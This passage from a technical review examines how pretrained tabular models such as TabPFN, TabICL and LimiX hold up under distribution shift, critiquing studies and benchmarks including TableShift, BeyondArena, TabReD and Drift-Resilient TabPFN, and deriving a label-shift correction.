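Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine pretrained models on TableShift data in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026). The models were four versions of TabPFN (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), TabICL, TabICLv2, Mitra, LimiX and TabFM, all with default settings. They gave each model TableShift's training rows as labelled examples and repeated every run with five random seeds.

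| Task | OOD test data | Labelled rows | ID test rows | OOD test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan (HELOC) | People with poor credit ratings | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Child has high blood lead | Poorer families | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Person votes | Southern states | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest drops for blood lead and the smallest for voting. Models with higher in-distribution scores tended to have higher out-of-distribution scores, as with older tabular models. Loza and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are not inherently robust to distribution shift.

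That may well be true, but this study can't establish it, because it reports no results for boosted trees or any other model without pretraining.

The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty in the ID scores. A standard approximation for the standard error of a ROC-AUC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). On HELOC, the models' ID scores were between 0.70 and 0.74. With 278 borrowers and a score of 0.72, the standard error would be 0.030 if half of the borrowers had fallen behind. In fact about a quarter had, which puts it between 0.03 and 0.04. A 95% interval therefore extends at least 0.06 in each direction, as far as the largest gap in the whole study.

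The blood-lead task has more test rows but hardly more information, because only 2.9% of the ID children (about 43 of 1,476) had high lead levels. At a ROC-AUC near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04, so even a drop of 0.060 could be due to chance. Only the voting task has a large enough ID test set, with a standard error of around 0.005, and its gaps were the smallest.

Repeating the runs with five seeds doesn't address this, because the seeds don't change which people are in the test set. The drops in nine models aren't nine independent findings either, because all nine ranked the same 278 borrowers. If those borrowers happened to be easy to rank, every model would seem to lose accuracy on the OOD data. Comparisons between models on the same rows are more reliable. On HELOC's 6,914 OOD borrowers, TabICL and TabICLv2 scored highest although their ID scores were only moderate, so the OOD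 ranking there did not simply follow the ID ranking.

### Labels that don't fit

Loza and colleagues also compare models by their pretraining data. They class the TabPFN versions and TabFM as pretrained on real data, TabICL and LimiX on synthetic data, and Mitra on a mixture. The average gap was 0.019 for the "real" group, 0.015 for Mitra and 0.012 for the "synthetic" group. They conclude that pretraining on real data does not bring robustness.

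The grouping is wrong for several of the models. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes TabPFN-3 as "pretrained exclusively on synthetic data". Zhang and colleagues describe TabPFN v2 the same way, and Loza and colleagues themselves write that TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. Mitra's mixture combines two kinds of synthetic data, not real and synthetic data. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about pretraining on real data.

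The study is also inconsistent about whether every model lost accuracy. It states that no model's OOD score matches its ID score on any dataset, but it also reports negative gaps for some models in the mixed and synthetic groups, meaning that they did slightly better on the OOD data. Small negative gaps would be unsurprising given the standard errors, but they would make the claim that all models get worse false.

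Treating HELOC as a test of label shift is also a problem. The share of borrowers who fell behind more than doubles, but pure label shift doesn't affect ROC-AUC, so any real drop must have another cause. One possible cause is that the OOD borrowers all have poor credit ratings and are therefore harder to tell apart. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term "label shift" loosely in TableShift. Loza and colleagues call label shift the most relevant type of shift for pretrained models, even though their largest drops were on blood lead, not HELOC.

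The models didn't always use the same labelled rows either. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 rows, fewer than the blood-lead and voting tasks provide, and LimiX had to use a subsample for blood lead even on a graphics card with 47 gigabytes of memory. The voting results omit LimiX and TabFM. Mitra had the largest drop on HELOC, but the row limit doesn't apply there and so can't explain that drop.

### Does TabPFN's lead over trees grow under shift?

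Two earlier studies do include trees. In both, TabPFN's position relative to them changes little when the data shift.

*LimiX* (2025), the report that introduced the model of that name, compares 15 methods on ten TableShift tasks. The researchers limited every training and test set to 10,000 rows and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows eight of the methods.

| Model | Pretrained on | ROC-AUC, ID | ROC-AUC, OOD | Gap |
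|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX | Synthetic tables | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.042 |
| TabICL | Synthetic tables | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.048 |
| TabPFN v2 | Synthetic tables | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.044 |
| CatBoost | – | 0.840 | 0.793 | 0.047 |
| Ordinary neural network | – | 0.839 | 0.792 | 0.047 |
| LightGBM | – | 0.836 | 0.790 | 0.046 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.830 | 0.783 | 0.047 |
| TabDPT | Real tables | 0.822 | 0.763 | 0.059 |

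TabPFN v2 leads XGBoost by 0.011 in-distribution and 0.014 out-of-distribution. It leads CatBoost by 0.001 in-distribution and 0.004 out-of-distribution. Both leads are 0.003 larger out-of-distribution, a difference that is too small to matter in practice and could be noise, since the report gives no standard errors for these averages.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of effective robustness. A straight line fitted to the ten methods that learn each task from scratch predicts OOD scores of 0.793 for TabPFN v2, 0.799 for TabICL and 0.800 for LimiX. TabPFN v2 is 0.004 above the line, TabICL is on it and LimiX is 0.006 above. The ten baseline methods lie up to 0.005 from the line, so only LimiX is farther from it than they are, and only slightly. LimiX's developers, who ran the test, suggest that its causal training data and its method of filling in masked values help it find causal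 relations. But TabICL was also trained on tables made with causal models, and it has no advantage here.

TabDPT is 0.011 below the line. It is a better test of pretraining on real tables than the grouping by Loza and colleagues, though it is only one model. It also compresses any table with more than 100 columns, which may reduce its accuracy regardless of its training data.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, found a less favourable result for TabPFN. They used three TableShift tasks and six shifts from WhyShift, including one from California to Puerto Rico. The next table gives average ranks among seven methods (1 is best) over accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC.

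| Model | Average rank, ID | Average rank, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

TabPFN v2 performed worse than the tree models both before and after the shift. Its weaker ID results came from F1 and balanced accuracy, which depend on how well a model finds the rarer class. Its average accuracy on the nine ID test sets was 82.7%, slightly above XGBoost's 82.5%, but XGBoost was more accurate on the shifted data. XGBoost's lead was smaller under covariate shift than under concept shift. That fits the way PFNs learn, though with nine datasets the difference may come from the particular tasks.

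The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different numbers of rows. *LimiX* used at most 10,000 training rows, the most that Prior Labs designed TabPFN v2 to handle, so the trees had less data than they could have used. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 rows per task in total, and in eight of their nine tasks the training set exceeded that 10,000-row limit. Newer versions accept a million rows, so rerunning the comparison with TabPFN-3.5 on the full TableShift data would test the current method more fairly.

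TabPFN can have a much larger lead on small tables under pure covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost on two engineering datasets, one on aerofoil noise (1,503 rows) and one on concrete strength (1,030 rows). They created two shifts for each dataset by resampling the test rows to favour certain inputs. TabPFN's mean squared error was between 27% and 63% of XGBoost's. Resampling by input leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so the relationship between inputs and labels in the labelled rows still held for the test rows. Zhang and colleagues don't report errors on unshifted test rows, so TabPFN's lead may have been just as large without the shift.

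### Altered queries

Researchers can also create a shift by altering the test rows, which lets them control its kind and severity. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, using six datasets on gut bacteria. Each dataset covers between 54 and 344 people and has several hundred columns, each giving the share of one species in a person's sample. The models predict whether the person has a disease such as cirrhosis or type 2 diabetes.

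Most entries in such tables are zero, either because a species is absent or because the laboratory missed it. The researchers kept the labelled rows unchanged and altered the queries in three ways that imitate differences between laboratories. They removed abundant species, turned small values into zeros, or replaced zeros with values seen in other people, but did not alter the species that best predicted the disease. They compared TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and ConTextTab (which also reads column names) with a random forest and XGBoost.

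Replacing zeros hurt performance most. TabDPT's ROC-AUC fell by up to 0.32. It had 23 statistically significant drops across datasets and severities, compared with 16 for TabICL and 12 for ConTextTab. TabPFN and the two tree-based models had fewer. Adding zeros lowered ROC-AUC by up to 0.12 for ConTextTab and 0.11 for TabICL, while the tree-based models lost modest amounts on some datasets and TabPFN held up comparatively well. TabDPT improved by as much as 0.20. Removing abundant species had mild effects on most datasets, and on one of them the random forest gained 0.07 on average.

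No pretrained model was clearly more robust than the tree-based models here, and three of the four were less robust when zeros became other values. The comparison is stricter than it may seem because the random forest and XGBoost each used a fixed 100 trees.

The altered species still carried information about the disease. To decide which species to protect, the researchers removed the best predictors one at a time until a random forest trained on the rest lost more than 0.03 of ROC-AUC, so the altered species could probably still predict the disease nearly as well as the full table. Replacing their values removes information as well as making the queries look unfamiliar, and the study can't separate the two effects.

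Perciballi and colleagues' explanations for the differences between models are also tentative. They suggest that TabDPT learned from data with many zeros and so can't match denser queries to its labelled rows, which would account for both its losses and its gains. But they attribute TabICL's losses to realistic distributions it learned in pretraining, even though they earlier describe it as trained on synthetic data with no knowledge of real distributions.

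### Altered labelled rows

Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost under eight alterations on 49 classification datasets, with ten random seeds each. Most of the alterations affect the labelled rows. The table gives accuracy in percent and TabPFN's lead in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Alteration | TabPFN v2 | XGBoost | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 82.8 | 2.6 |
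| Extra noisy rows | 84.5 | 82.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong labels on the most central rows | 82.8 | 78.2 | 4.6 |
| Mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 85.5 | 82.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong labels near the boundary between classes | 84.3 | 81.9 | 2.4 |
| Values warped by a cube function | 84.8 | 82.8 | 2.0 |
| Values warped by an exponential function | 81.0 | 79.6 | 1.4 |
| Values replaced by their ranks | 75.6 | 73.7 | 2.0 |
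| Main patterns of variation shrunk, minor ones enlarged | 79.6 | 75.8 | 3.9 |

TabPFN leads in every row. Its lead averages 2.7 points across the eight alterations, almost the same as its 2.6-point lead on clean data. The lead shrinks under five alterations and grows under three, but most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the clean-data lead (95% interval: 1.0 to 4.7 points).

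In a related comparison on 24 of the datasets, TabPFN lost fewer points than a tuned XGBoost under five alterations and more under three. When values were replaced by their ranks, TabPFN lost 8.0 points, XGBoost lost 7.6, and an ordinary neural network lost only 4.3. TabPFN may have lost more than the neural network because it relies on distances between rows to decide which are similar, and ranking discards those distances.

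Some of the alterations are not distribution shifts in the usual sense. In their detailed description of the last one, Biloš and colleagues apply it to the labelled rows and queries together, so the two still match. The same is probably true of the cube function. XGBoost's accuracy on the 24 datasets didn't change at all under it, as expected if the labelled rows and queries were transformed the same way, since trees use only the order of values.

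The wrong labels come closest to concept shift, because they make the relation between inputs and outcome differ between the labelled rows and the queries. TabPFN's lead grew by 2 points when the errors were on central rows and hardly changed when they were near the boundary. But the errors were scattered, so a model can often compensate for a mislabelled row by relying on correctly labelled rows around it. It can't do that when the labelled rows consistently show a different relation, as the Dresden records did for albumin.

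## BeyondArena: predicting for new groups and later dates

TableShift's designers chose splits with large gaps, and the altered tables described above were artificial. In everyday use, data more often shift because time passes or because someone applies a model to a hospital, customer or country that wasn't in its training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers both.

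### Random, temporal and grouped splits

The right way to test a model depends on its intended use. Purucker and colleagues give the example of two people with the same table of transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions. The unchecked transactions come from the same period as the labelled ones, so a test on randomly chosen rows is appropriate. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens. That model will only be used on transactions later than its training data, so its test rows should be later too. A random split would overstate its performance, because the model could train on some transactions from a wave of fraud and then be tested on others from the same wave.

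In a temporal split, every test row is later than every training row. In a grouped split, all rows from the same group go into either the training set or the test set, so the test groups are absent from training. Sometimes the whole group has one label, as when a bank decides from a series of transactions whether a customer is a fraudster. In other tasks, each row has its own label, as when a model predicts outcomes for individual patients at a new hospital.

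Unlike in the forecasting tasks described earlier, each new row in a temporal split comes with its own inputs, such as a payment amount, and the model only has to predict the label.

Using the wrong split can change both the models' errors and their ranking. Purucker and colleagues tested six models on two grouped datasets with both kinds of split. In one dataset, musk, the rows describe different shapes of the same molecules. Under a random split, nearly every model had an error of zero on musk, presumably because the training data included other shapes of each test molecule. The models' ranking also changed between the two splits. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the other dataset.

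### The models and their scores

BeyondArena examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had not been collected for prediction. Of the 142 kept, 103 use random splits, 21 use temporal splits and 18 use grouped splits. Training sets range from about 100 rows to a million. For the temporal datasets, BeyondArena chose several cut-off dates, trained models on everything before each date and tested them on the days or months that followed.

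BeyondArena compares 11 models. It uses three pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) in context, with default settings and no fine-tuning. The eight conventional models are a linear model, two kinds of random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, and two neural networks (RealMLP and TabM). For each conventional model, it tries 25 random configurations and also combines the results into an ensemble.

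The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating from chess calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The benchmark fixes XGBoost with default settings at 1000, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The table's last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, than the listed method's, so smaller numbers are better.

| Method | Elo | Distance from the best |
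|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1283 | 10.3% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | 9.6% |
| TabM, tuned ensemble | 1212 | 11.8% |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1208 | 12.4% |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | 9.8% |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1188 | 12.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned ensemble | 1138 | 14.6% |
| TabDPT | 1052 | 17.3% |
| XGBoost, default | 1000 | 17.6% |

RealMLP wins most often, but TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 are closer to the best method on average. This is true even though the researchers did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. On those datasets, they gave both models the score of a default random forest, one of the weakest methods in the comparison.

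On half of the 142 datasets, the best of the three pretrained models did significantly better than every conventional model. On another 20%, it matched the best conventional model, and on the remaining 42 datasets the conventional models clearly won. A user wouldn't know in advance which pretrained model would do best on a given dataset. TabICLv2 came first most often, on 19% of the datasets.

The pretrained models won mostly on datasets with random splits. On temporal, grouped and large datasets they rarely came first, and in aggregate they trailed the tuned conventional models. The next table shows the top method for each part of the benchmark and the share of method pairs whose results differ significantly.

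| Datasets | Number | Top method | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | 43.9% |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | 5.1% |
| Up to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 55.8% |
| Over 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 55.8% |

On grouped data, only 18 of 351 pairs of methods differ significantly, so most of that ranking could be due to chance.

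### Dataset size or distribution shift?

Pretrained models' weak results on temporal splits could be due to table size rather than change over time. Of the 21 temporal datasets, 12 (57%) have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the other datasets, and pretrained models do badly on large tables in general.

To separate these effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a regression to all 142 datasets. For each dataset, they took the best rank that any pretrained model reached among 28 entries, which include default and tuned versions of the conventional models. They also added TabPFN-3, which can run on the large datasets, and left out the substituted random-forest scores. The regression has the form

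best rank = a + b₁ × temporal + b₂ × grouped + b₃ × large + …,

where each property is 1 if the dataset has it and 0 otherwise. A coefficient of 5 means that the best pretrained model ranks five places lower on datasets with that property, with the other properties held equal.

| Property | Places lost, property alone | Places lost, all properties together | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
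| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| A column with over 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| Over 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

Only dataset size and grouped splits remain significant in the regression. Accounting for size almost eliminates the disadvantage on temporal data but hardly changes the one on grouped data. The grouped-data disadvantage is also about the same (5.6 places) among the 120 datasets with at most 100,000 training rows.

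The regression is good evidence that dataset size explains much of the poor result on temporal data, but it doesn't show that pretrained models handle drift as well as conventional ones. The interval still includes a loss of three places. Only nine temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer, and more than half of the large datasets are temporal, so there is little data for separating the effect of size from that of drift.

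Another comparison shows that pretrained models can lose their lead without any shift. BeyondArena includes 49 of the 51 datasets from TabArena, where pretrained models dominate. It also has 20 new datasets that meet TabArena's criteria, including random splits. On those 20, RealMLP beat all three pretrained models. Purucker and colleagues point out that several of the new datasets are near TabArena's upper size limit and many have a large number of columns or categories. Developers may also have tuned their pretrained models to do well on TabArena, but this comparison can't show whether they did.

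### Keeping or dropping the group identifier

The result for grouped data depends partly on how the benchmark treats the column that identifies each row's group, such as a hospital ID. When each row has its own label, BeyondArena removes this column so that models don't learn patterns specific to the training groups. When a whole group shares one label, it replaces the column with 50 summaries of the group's rows, such as averages.

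Purucker and colleagues tested this choice on seven models with default settings. For tasks in which each row has its own label, keeping the identifier changed the ranking considerably (Kendall's tau was 0.43). Most models did better under the benchmark's usual treatment, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without that treatment. They conclude that their grouped results are biased against TabPFN-2.6, so some of the six places it lost on grouped data may be due to the set-up.

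The identifier helps even though the test groups are new, plausibly because it shows which labelled rows belong together. Suppose a table has 1,000 patients from five hospitals. For anything that differs between hospitals, such as how staff record oxygen, the table contains only five examples. A model without the identifier can't easily detect this and may treat the rows as 1,000 independent examples.

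Conventional models can also learn about groups through tuning. BeyondArena tests each configuration on groups left out of training, which favours configurations that work for new groups. The pretrained models have no such step, as Prior Labs points out in its report on TabPFN-3.5.

### TabPFN-3.5

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall and improves on TabPFN-3 in every part of the benchmark. Tuned neural networks still score highest on the full grouped, temporal and large subsets, but by a smaller margin than before. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both grouped and temporal data. The temporal result rests on about nine datasets, by the count above, and Prior Labs itself advises caution about the exact order in the smaller subsets.

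These grouped results use a different protocol from the original benchmark. Where each row has its own label, Prior Labs gave the TabPFN models the group identifier. The next table shows how this changed Elo scores on the grouped datasets.

| Model | Up to 100,000 rows: without identifier | Up to 100,000 rows: with identifier | All sizes: without identifier | All sizes: with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
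| TabPFN-3.5 | 1240 | 1288 | 1187 | 1267 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1139 | 1176 | 1078 | 1108 |
| TabFM | 1167 | 1187 | – | – |

With the identifier, TabPFN-3.5 rises from sixth place to first on the smaller grouped datasets, and from ninth to fourth on all grouped datasets. It therefore needs the identifier to match conventional models on grouped data.

Allowing the identifier is reasonable, because a hospital network knows which hospital each patient attended and can give this information to a model. But Prior Labs tried several ways of encoding the identifier for each family of models and used the one that worked best. If it judged this by the benchmark's test scores, as its description suggests, the reported scores are probably a little too high. Among the conventional models, it tried the identifier only on the default versions. None of them improved, but Prior Labs acknowledges that the tuned ensembles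 might have.

TabPFN-3.5 leads TabPFN-3 by about 100 points on grouped data even when neither model receives the identifier. The grouped tables in TabPFN-3.5's synthetic training data may have helped, but Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes numbers, and the report doesn't test the grouped training separately.

Four of BeyondArena's ten authors, including Purucker, declare that they work with Prior Labs, and all four contributed to TabPFN-3.5. Other BeyondArena authors helped create RealMLP and TabICLv2. The original benchmark doesn't appear to favour the company, since it exposed weaknesses in TabPFN and ranked it below RealMLP. A greater concern is that developers can improve a model on a known benchmark more than on new data. Prior Labs adjusted TabPFN-3.5's synthetic data for grouped tables, wide tables and columns with many categories, all weak points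 that BeyondArena had identified. Tests on datasets that neither team selected would show how far the improvement extends.

### Rankings without paired scores

BeyondArena shows which models predict best for new groups and later dates, but not which lose the least accuracy. Measuring that loss would require an ID score for each model on the same dataset, from held-out rows in the training period or training groups.

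Suppose RealMLP has a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on a temporal dataset and TabPFN has 0.78. If their ID scores were 0.90 and 0.84, TabPFN would have lost less than RealMLP (0.06 against 0.10), but if they were 0.82 and 0.84, it would have lost more (0.06 against 0.02). RealMLP would win on BeyondArena in both cases. Without paired scores, nobody can fit the line that effective robustness requires.

Comparing a model's Elo on temporal datasets with its Elo on random ones doesn't solve the problem, because these are different datasets. Purucker and colleagues also classify datasets by how people would use the model, not by how much the data change. Some of the temporal datasets may hardly shift, and we would learn little about robustness from a model's score on those.

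An earlier benchmark, *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024), does provide paired scores. It contains eight large industrial datasets with temporal splits, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. The researchers had found that 53 of the 100 datasets in earlier benchmarks could plausibly drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it. On TabReD, boosted trees and fairly simple neural networks did best. Methods that look up similar training rows did worse, although they had done well on older benchmarks.

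To measure the effect of time, Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal and three random splits of each dataset, with equal numbers of rows, and tested four models on them. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost did worse relative to the neural networks under the temporal splits than under the random ones. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift, or may exploit information that leaks between neighbouring dates in a random split. If so, a pretrained model could lose less accuracy than XGBoost without being more robust than an ordinary neural network. None of the four models was pretrained, so the experiment doesn't test pretraining directly.

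The differences between methods on TabReD are often small. On the house-price data, XGBoost had a lower error than CatBoost in the original study (0.242 against 0.248). In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), which used the same temporal splits, CatBoost had the slightly lower error (0.2469 against 0.2475).

TabReD's rankings also depend on which rows researchers use to tune the models. Rubachev and colleagues set aside the most recent data before the cut-off date for choosing each model's settings, so the models never trained on the rows closest in time to the test. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, instead chose these validation rows at random from the whole period before the cut-off. Performance on the same test rows improved, most of all for methods that look up similar rows, and the ranking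 moved closer to the usual one on data without shift. When Cai and Ye kept the validation and test rows fixed and changed only the delay between training and test, models with the shorter delay did better around the cut-off date.

This matters for comparisons with TabPFN, which needs no validation data and so can use every labelled row up to the cut-off. If the conventional models could not train on the most recent rows, TabPFN could seem more robust to changes over time only because its data were newer. BeyondArena avoids this by dividing the training period into intervals, training a conventional model several times with a different interval left out each time, and averaging the predictions. Together, those models train on every row that TabPFN receives.

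## Drift-Resilient TabPFN and other attempts to handle shift

A standard PFN trains on synthetic tables whose labelled rows and queries follow the same process. To make PFNs more robust to changes over time, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues trained one on tables that shift over time in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024). Researchers have also tried remedies that keep the pretrained network and need less computation. They correct its predictions for a new outcome rate, retrain a tiny part of it to protect small groups, or monitor it for signs of failure.

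### Synthetic tables that change over time

As in ordinary TabPFN training, a program first draws a random causal model. Each variable in it depends on a weighted sum of the variables that point to it:

zⱼ = hⱼ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ zᵢ, εⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the effect of variable i on variable j, εⱼ is random noise and hⱼ is a randomly chosen function.

The program then divides the table into periods and selects a few of the causal relations to change. A second random causal model takes the period t as input and produces the weights wᵢⱼ(t) for the selected relations. Because one model produces all the changes, they are often correlated, as they might be when a new hospital policy affects several treatments at once.

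The input columns and the outcome are variables chosen at random from the first model, so the same procedure can produce covariate, label or concept shift, or a mixture, depending on where the changing relations lie relative to those variables.

Finally, the program splits the table at some period. The network receives the earlier rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the later rows. It also receives every row's period, encoded as one linear term and several sine waves. Helli and colleagues trained the network on about 31 million such tables.

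In an invented example, a treatment's effect on a risk score is 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in four labelled periods. A model that pools the periods would assume an effect of about 0.55 in the fifth, whereas Drift-Resilient TabPFN could learn to continue the trend and predict −0.2. If the effect had instead stayed at 1.0 for four periods and then dropped to −0.2, the labelled rows would have contained no sign of the change.

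On a toy dataset of moving clusters, the drift-trained network worked as intended. Given data from four periods, it moved the boundary between the classes to follow the clusters through the next three, and its predictions became less certain over time. Ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

### Results on later periods

Helli and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets, all small. They split each dataset at three dates and held out 10% of the rows before each date as the in-distribution test set. They compared the model with ordinary TabPFN, tuned boosted trees and several neural-network methods. They also varied the data they gave the other methods: all rows with the period as a column, all rows without it, or only the last period before the split.

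The table shows results on the real datasets. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD | ROC-AUC, ID | ROC-AUC, OOD | Calibration error, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 81.4% | 73.6% | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.062 |
| TabPFN, with period | 82.2% | 71.2% | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.083 |
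| TabPFN, without period | 81.3% | 70.4% | 0.882 | 0.820 | 0.106 |
| CatBoost, with period | 80.7% | 68.7% | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.161 |
| XGBoost, with period | 79.7% | 68.0% | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.147 |

Drift training raised OOD accuracy by 2.4 points over the best alternative, but ROC-AUC by only 0.002, well within the uncertainty. The model therefore ranked cases about as well as before, and the accuracy gain probably came from better probabilities, which fits the lower calibration error.

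Drift-Resilient TabPFN reduced the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to 7.8 points, from 11.0 for TabPFN given the period as an input. A quarter of that reduction came from lower in-distribution accuracy.

The improvement was much larger on the synthetic datasets, where OOD accuracy rose from 66.5% for the best alternative to 75.4%, and ROC-AUC from 0.749 to 0.844. These datasets account for nearly all of the paper's overall gain in ROC-AUC, from 0.786 to 0.832 across all 18 datasets. Their trends are more regular than those in the real datasets. Adding the period as a column raised ordinary TabPFN's OOD ROC-AUC from 0.631 to 0.749 on the synthetic datasets but made no meaningful difference on the real ones. Helli and colleagues write that real shifts are often complex and much harder to extrapolate.

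The table also compares ordinary TabPFN with boosted trees. With the period included, TabPFN's lead over CatBoost in ROC-AUC shrank from 0.032 in-distribution to 0.020 out-of-distribution, while its lead in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.5 points. TabPFN was again better both before and after the shift, but there was no consistent sign that it lost less performance.

### A test on other kinds of shift

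Nguyen and colleagues ran the drift model on 14 datasets, one of them in two versions, and found that it did not close the shift gap. They report that its OOD accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than ordinary TabPFN's. The average shift gap hardly changed, at 12.0 points for ordinary TabPFN and 11.7 for the drift model.

Only seven of the datasets are ordinary tables. The others began as photographs, tissue slides or texts, which other pretrained networks converted into rows of 512 to 1,024 numbers. The drift model's out-of-distribution accuracy was on average 0.3 points higher on the ordinary tables and 2.8 points lower on the rest.

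Even the small gain on tables comes from a single dataset, Covertype, where models learn to identify forest types at low elevations and are tested above 3,000 metres. Drift-Resilient TabPFN raised OOD accuracy by 3.8 points, to 10.6%, which is still too low to be useful. The gap between its ID and OOD accuracy was 16 points smaller, mostly because ID accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.7%.

This is not a fair test of a model built for gradual change, because most of the datasets have no sequence of earlier periods that could show a trend. In one, for example, the labelled patients come from a clinic in Cleveland and the test patients from a hospital in Hungary. Only one dataset, on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, is split by time. Its labelled calls date from May to August 2008 and its test calls from October and November, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. That was an abrupt change,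 and the two models' OOD accuracies differed by 0.1 points.

The drift model also builds on the first version of TabPFN, which supports at most 100 columns, while the ordinary TabPFN in this test appears to be version 2.5. This difference could explain the drift model's losses on image data. The original study compared models with the same amount of pretraining, so it is better evidence about the effect of drift training.

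The later test does show that training for one kind of shift gives no general protection. Nguyen and colleagues add that a user can't verify in advance that a shift will be the kind the model was trained for.

### Correcting for a new outcome rate

Label shift has an exact correction. Under label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, so Bayes' rule gives

p_old(y|x) = p(x|y) p_old(y) / p_old(x),

p_new(y|x) = p(x|y) p_new(y) / p_new(x).

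Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)].

The last factor is the same for every outcome, so we can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) p_new(y) / p_old(y).

*TAFFY* (2026) applies the same relation in the other direction, to create label shift by giving some classes more weight.

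In the invented hospitals from the first section, a model predicted a 12% risk of death for older patients where 8% of all patients died. At the hospital with label shift, 16% died. The correction is:

- death: 0.12 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.240
- survival: 0.88 × 0.84/0.92 = 0.803

The corrected risk is 0.240/(0.240 + 0.803), or 23%, which is the true rate there. The correction multiplies every patient's odds of death by 2.19, so their ranking by risk and the ROC-AUC don't change.

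The correction makes predictions worse if the shift is of another kind. At the hospital with covariate shift, the death rate rose to 10.4% because more patients were old, but the 12% prediction was still right. Correcting for the higher death rate would raise that prediction to 15.4%.

When a user only needs a yes-or-no answer, moving the decision threshold has the same effect as correcting the probabilities. If both outcomes are equally common in the new data, the corrected probability of the outcome that is rarer in the labelled rows exceeds 50% exactly when its original probability exceeds its share of those rows.

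McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested this threshold with TabPFN-2.5 on 11 datasets. The rarer class made up 5% to 30% of the labelled rows but half of the queries. Accuracy on whichever class the model predicted less accurately rose from 44.6% to 72.9%, and the average over both classes rose from 71.0% to 79.3%. Discarding labelled rows of the more common class worked about as well. Repeating rows of the rarer class worked worse than leaving the data unchanged, because TabPFN fitted the repeated rows too closely.

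McDowell and colleagues describe TabPFN as biased towards the more common class when the labelled rows are unbalanced. But their queries were always balanced, so even probabilities that were perfect for the class frequencies in the labelled rows would have looked biased. The apparent bias comes more from the label shift that the researchers introduced than from a defect in TabPFN.

### When the new rate is unknown

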